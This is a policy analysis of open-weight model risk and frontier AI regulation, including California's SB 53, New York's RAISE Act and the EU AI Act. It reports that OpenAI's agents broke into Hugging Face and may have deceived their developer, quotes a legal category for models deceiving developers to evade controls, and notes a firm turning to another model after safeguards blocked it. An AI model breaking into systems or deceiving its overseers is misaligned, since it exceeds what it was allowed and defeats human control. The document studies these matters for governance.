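AISI lists several benefits of open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. The models are also cheap, for criminals as well as legitimate users. At list prices, one long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

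In an emergency, an organisation may need a model that a few firms don't control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help. Trusted access could solve this problem for organisations that register in advance, but a firm under attack may not have time to apply.

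Despite these benefits, a particular release may still be too dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge this. Under their framework, an analyst should name a specific threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and show how much risk open models add (their marginal risk). The analyst should then assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions. Using this framework, they found little marginal risk from the automated discovery of software flaws, but much more from non-consensual intimate images, an ordinary misuse.

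The method is still sound, but the finding about hacking predates Kimi K3, which anyone can download and which has finished The Last Ones.

The choice of baseline matters for open-weight models as it does for closed ones. Kimi K3 got only six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 in the same simulated attack. A series of gains that small could take open-weight models all the way to step 32 without any single release looking reckless compared with the models already available.

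Moonshot uses a different baseline. It says in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But frontier models come with filters and account checks, and a slightly weaker model without them may be much more useful to a criminal.

### The dispute over Kimi

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on Fable's answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions within hours.

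Trump administration officials considered a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national-security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta replied that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides* reports that a group of 179 start-ups warned the administration that losing foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence". The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

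Most of this argument was about money and intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the free models, while start-ups build products on them. According to The Week's *AI*, Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, called the Chinese models "full AI communism" because he expected them to lead governments to provide AI as public infrastructure. His objection to open weights was unrelated to terrorism.

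The evidence on misuse came from the joint British and American test, published on 23 July. In 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never gained the ability to run its own commands, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Moonshot published the weights as planned.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. If this hypothesis is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. But developers have other ways to teach hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and the model then beat Fable 5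 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws.

### Four options, at home and abroad

A government could require testing before release and forbid domestic developers from publishing models that fail. The testers would have to remove the safeguards and train the model further, since users will do both. As the Kimi test shows, officials can test a foreign model while it is still a hosted service and warn defenders about it, but they can't stop the developer from publishing the weights.

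Developers can also **remove dangerous data** before training. Moonshot did this for K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0 percent on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the filtering. The filtered model failed twice as often but still beat its predecessor. Removal seems to work better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology material out of the training data of small models, which then resisted extensive further training on text about biological threats. The models could still use dangerous information provided in the prompt, so removal is less effective where the missing facts are easy to find.

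Z.ai chose to **delay** the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. In the example of the million computers, two more weeks would cut the number still vulnerable by about 29 percent, and six more months by over 98 percent. Two weeks helps, but it is very short for a hospital. A delay also loses its value as soon as a rival publishes an equally capable model.

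The last option is to **restrict only models above a capability threshold**, which would leave most open-weight models alone. Much depends on where the threshold is. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed for extra cyber safeguards would have covered Kimi K3, because a model only has to complete The Last Ones once to meet it. As Toner's argument implies, more developers will be able to cross any fixed threshold each year, so the restriction will get harder to enforce. It makes most sense as a temporary measure that ends when the defences are ready, though in biology that might take many years.

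| Option | If the developer is under the government's control | If the developer is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can block a dangerous release | Gives warning only |
| Removing data | Can be a legal duty | Depends on the developer or its own government |
| Delay | Can last until important fixes are in place | Depends on the developer, and may be too short |
| Capability threshold | Can keep the most dangerous weights private | Can bind local hosts, but hardly stops downloads |

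The right-hand column matters most for the United States because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. If Congress had banned the publication of Ergo, an attacker could still have downloaded the more capable K3.1 Pro. American restrictions would reduce the danger only if they also covered foreign models, or if American open-weight developers overtook the Chinese ones.

Stout explains why covering foreign models is legally difficult. A trade blacklisting restricts what American firms may supply to a company, but it doesn't prevent Americans from downloading a free file from it. A ban under the emergency economic powers law would conflict with that law's exemption for informational materials. Rules for companies that host models stand a better chance in court, and in 2025 officials considered letting American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted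 liability for breaches. Such a rule could reach many users of a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would do little about people running GLM-5.3 Flash on their own servers or about hosts in third countries.

China's government has more power over these developers and has started to consider using it. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. Attackers could use the same downloadable models against hospitals and power stations in China as in the United States, so Beijing has a reason to limit the most dangerous releases even without an agreement with Washington.

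## Duties that laws and governments have placed on developers

Besides regulating models or their uses, a government can regulate the company that develops the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend this for frontier AI. Under their plan, whether a law applies to a developer would depend on the developer's characteristics, such as how much it spends. The law would cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including those unrelated to a particular model.

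Some writers compare the regulation of frontier AI with that of drugs and banks. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Bank regulators supervise the whole company, because bad management can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Frontier AI looks more like banking in this respect, since a developer can change a model's filters, tools or customers the day after the model passes a test.

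A law about the properties of models would also fail to cover dangers that don't come from any single model. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In another, a disloyal employee sabotages the company's safety systems.

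Regulating the company also removes the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one would need a rule for how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision likely to greatly increase capability.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. In July 2025 they thought five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

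A company that spends $1.5 billion a year could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing the work between two subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Banking law already addresses this tactic by treating companies under common control as one. The attempt would also be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that this threshold, like any based on size, misses small developers with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if such models spread, and think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. This gap weakens a law against misuse more than a law against sabotage or loss of control, because a misuser needs a capable model, whatever the size of the company that made it.

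### What California requires

SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. The law's heaviest duties depend on revenue rather than spending, so a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would not face them, though the sample clause would probably cover it.

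A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the enacted text at AGORA, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

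Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A small developer's report covers little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

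Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for it. Other staff don't have this protection, so a programmer on another team who discovered the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report but face no fine if they don't. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

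A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the large category, and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to follow its framework. If it cared only about money, it would launch on time and pay the fine, even if it was certain to get caught. A court could change this by counting each day or each customer as a separate violation, but the law has no rule for counting violations. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

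### Holding a company to its own promises

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking the frameworks they wrote themselves, but it sets no common standard for how safe a model must be. Suppose one company promises a filter that catches 95 percent of dangerous biology requests, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". The first company breaks the law if its filter catches 93 percent, while the second might comply with a filter that catches 60 percent. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to promise as little as they reasonably can.

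The first public dispute over such a promise came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards against going rogue for any model with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

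A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but the company's position is awkward because it wrote the rule, interpreted it after the release and then cited its ambiguity as part of its defence. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule, though its instruction to construe the act liberally might lead a judge to read the ambiguity against OpenAI too.

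The arrangement spares legislators from having to know which filter works best, and it prevents a company from quietly dropping a safeguard it has promised to keep. The company can still drop one openly by amending its framework and publishing its reasons. Customers and journalists may object, but the attorney general can't sue merely because the new framework is weaker.

### Reports that come after the harm

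A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
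- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the first three require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, but it concerns misbehavior by a model rather than misuse by a person.

This makes the reporting duty almost useless for preventing a misuser's first attack. Suppose a terrorist gets past a model's safeguards and receives expert help with a pathogen, and the developer notices a week later. Nobody is ill yet, so none of the four events has happened. The 24-hour limit doesn't help because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The developer may call the police, as Anthropic did after the chikungunya request, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. The developer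 also doesn't have to report a theft of weights until the thief or a buyer has hurt someone.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that wasn't misuse but showed how narrow SB 53's list is. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test arguably wasn't designed to provoke this. They thought the hardest part to show was that the break-in demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

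Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The law requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a channel through which developers can submit reports confidentially, and the state's public-records law doesn't apply to them. Officials may pass reports on to the legislature or the federal government, but the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary.

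Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no one is hurt, and would give an agency the power to investigate. They also want more reporting on models that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less restricted than the ones on sale. More broadly, they argue that a reporting law exists to produce information, so it shouldn't require a developer to determine, before filing a report, whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown.

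### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same list of incidents but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules up to June 2026, notes that New York's legislators removed the bill's original whistleblower protections. CSIS considers this a missed opportunity because such protections cost little and can give early warning.

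Illinois made the more important change by requiring an outside evaluation. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York also dropped it after fierce opposition. An outside evaluator can test whether a filter works as well as its developer says and find gaps before an attacker does, but only with enough access and independence. When OpenAI invited researchers to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been adequate, according to Mission Local.

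On 9 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal to shield certified developers from lawsuits. As signed, it sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 tells the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

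Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't simply "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But both laws deal with audits needed for compliance with state law, and SB 53 doesn't require one. California therefore has rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even these rules because it feared they would conflict with national and international standards.

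### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates uses and models separately, and it sorts uses into tiers. It bans a few practices, such as nudification, and requires documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. EU lawmakers have postponed most of the high-risk requirements. Lighter rules require chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and most other uses face no special rules.

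The high-risk tier covers uses such as a bank approving loans with a model. Classifying a bioterrorist's use of AI this way would achieve little, because he wouldn't file the documentation. The rules on models therefore matter more for catastrophic misuse. All developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy. CSIS lists four further duties for developers whose models pose systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping it secure.

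A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it complies with California's SB 53, but it could still breach the AI Act's duty to reduce risk by leaving a serious risk in place. The Act's wording is broad, so most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which companies sign to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

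The Code requires developers to get outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or no suitable experts are available. The second exception could become important, because few people can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and some of them work for the developers.

In Europe, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report most other serious harm. So a developer would probably have to report a theft of model weights within five days, even if the thief hadn't yet used them.

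The EU's duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If the company expected a one-in-ten chance of the full fine, its expected loss would be $150 million, more than the cost of a $100 million safeguard.

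### Voluntary tests and a sudden order in Washington

The United States has no general federal law on frontier developers. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only once they had been "proven safe". At the start of June, President Trump instead signed an order creating a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal counterpart of Britain's AISI, also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

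On 12 June the same administration acted much more forcefully, using export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who wasn't an American citizen. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. The withdrawal kept the models from misusers for nearly three weeks, but also from legitimate users, such as hospitals that wanted to check their software for flaws.

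The two measures are hard to reconcile. An explicitly voluntary order sets few expectations, and a directive issued after release gives a company no chance to fix the problem first. A published rule stating which test results would block a release would be more predictable. It would probably also prevent more misuse, since the government could act before anyone had access to the model. Currently, a developer considering whether to decline a voluntary test knows that the government has stronger powers it could use.

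Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's July 2026 House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create something closer to a rule, because it sets a test for adequate precautions and gives the commerce secretary an emergency power. Congress hasn't passed it, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Some officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation, similar to the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Lawfare describes a version that all frontier developers would have to join. It would write rules with the force of law and enforce them on its members, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. In late September the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse an approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

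A self-regulatory body that developers must join, with an active supervisor, could require every developer to keep a tested biology filter, which no American state now requires. It could also let some companies agree on rules that suit them and burden a competitor. The outcome would depend largely on who appointed the body's board and whether the supervisor could reject a weak rule.

### Development for Congress, use for the states

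The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have divided AI regulation between the federal government and the states. States could have continued to regulate how people use AI, for example by punishing AI-assisted fraud or restricting the use of AI in hiring, but not how developers build frontier models. They could not have required safety frameworks or outside evaluations, so the draft would have preempted the core of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law.

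An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation gives the main argument for such a division. A farmer can build different pens for pigs whose meat will be sold in California, but a developer can't afford to train a different model for each state. If California changes how a company trains its model, people in Ohio, who had no vote on the change, get the changed model too.

This is a good argument against state rules on training, but it is much weaker against the laws states have passed, because a developer can satisfy several states with one framework and one set of reports. Illinois's evaluation might change a model indirectly if the evaluator finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, but people in other states would presumably welcome the fix. The argument would be stronger if states adopted conflicting duties, but they have mostly avoided this by copying each other.

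OpenAI has proposed that Congress build on this copying by turning recent and pending state laws into a national one, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Khan (2026), in *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the company's blueprint, which was published the day after the June order. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

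The line between development and use is also hard to draw. Suppose a state requires image generators to refuse to undress people in photographs. The law concerns one harmful use, but the developer might have to retrain the model to comply. The same is true of nearly every safeguard that stops misuse at the model. States could regulate models again if a court classed such rules as governing use, but otherwise they would be left to prosecute users and sue after the harm.

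### Britain and China

Britain relies mainly on cooperation. AISI tests frontier models through agreements with their developers and can publish warnings, as it did about hacking, but it can't block a release. This arrangement has given the government unusually good information about what the models can do, but it depends on companies continuing to grant access after an unwelcome result.

China's rules are binding, but catastrophic misuse is not their main target. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control what their models say, and services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that a model can satisfy China's censors and still help hackers.

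### Which duties could stop a misuser

The table considers one person, who has some laboratory training and wants to use a frontier model to make a biological weapon.

| Duty | Where | What it could do about him |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and risk reports | California, New York, Illinois | Nothing directly, though critics may press the developer to improve weak safeguards |
| Follow the published framework | California, New York, Illinois | Stop him, if the framework promises a safeguard that works |
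| Reduce serious risks | EU | Stop him, even if the developer would have preferred to promise less |
| Outside evaluation | Illinois, EU Code | Find a gap before he does |
| Keep weights secure | EU; in California, as part of the framework | Stop him from stealing the model, but not from opening an account |
| Protect whistleblowers | California, Illinois, EU | Bring a hidden weakness to light, if an employee knows of it |
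| Report incidents | All four | Help to stop the next attacker |
| Government tests before release | United States and Britain, voluntary | Find a gap, if the developer takes part and fixes it |
| Order to withdraw a model | EU; United States, through export controls | Cut him off, along with everybody else |

Only a few of these duties change what happens when someone asks a model for help with misuse. A filter may be in place because the developer promised one in its framework, because European law requires the developer to reduce the risk, or because the developer wanted one anyway. The other duties mostly make it more likely that somebody notices a missing or broken filter. This has some value, because a developer that must publish its test results would be embarrassed to report that it ran no tests. The law also helps careful companies by making their less careful rivals report too.

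SB 53 doesn't require a developer to check who its customers are, or to tell anyone when it finds one planning an attack. SB 1047 would at least have made the operators of large computing clusters check their customers, according to CSIS. The lack of a reporting duty looks strange beside the new federal policy on synthetic DNA, under which a certified supplier has to report a would-be attacker who orders part of a dangerous virus. If the same person had spent the previous month asking a chatbot how to grow the virus, the chatbot's developer could close his account without reporting him.

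A duty to report credible plans for mass-casualty attacks would fill this gap with little extra work for developers that already monitor their models. The duty would have to be narrow, because a novelist researching a thriller might ask some of the same questions, and police who received thousands of weak reports a week would soon stop reading them. It would also do nothing about someone who ran an open-weight model at home.

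### Enforcement so far

There appear to be no public penalties under SB 53 yet, and no fines under the EU's rules on AI models, which the Commission has been able to enforce for only four months. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the main legal action against a frontier developer, relies on older unfair competition and public nuisance law.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Such a failure would resemble the framework breaches that SB 53 punishes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. According to CBS News, OpenAI says it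 has investigated openly and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

The older laws offer the state stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only a civil penalty for a breach of its main duties. In the OpenAI case, the state also wants a court to order the company to change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. For its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A judge would thus have to weigh the benefits and dangers of frontier research with little guidance from the legislature.

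Private groups are also suing developers under unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems that they can't control. As evidence, it quotes the companies' own warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. These groups couldn't have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

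California has reasons to enforce its law, but also to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents. If the first summary is empty, readers won't be able to tell whether no serious incidents occurred, companies failed to report them, or they fell outside the law's definition.
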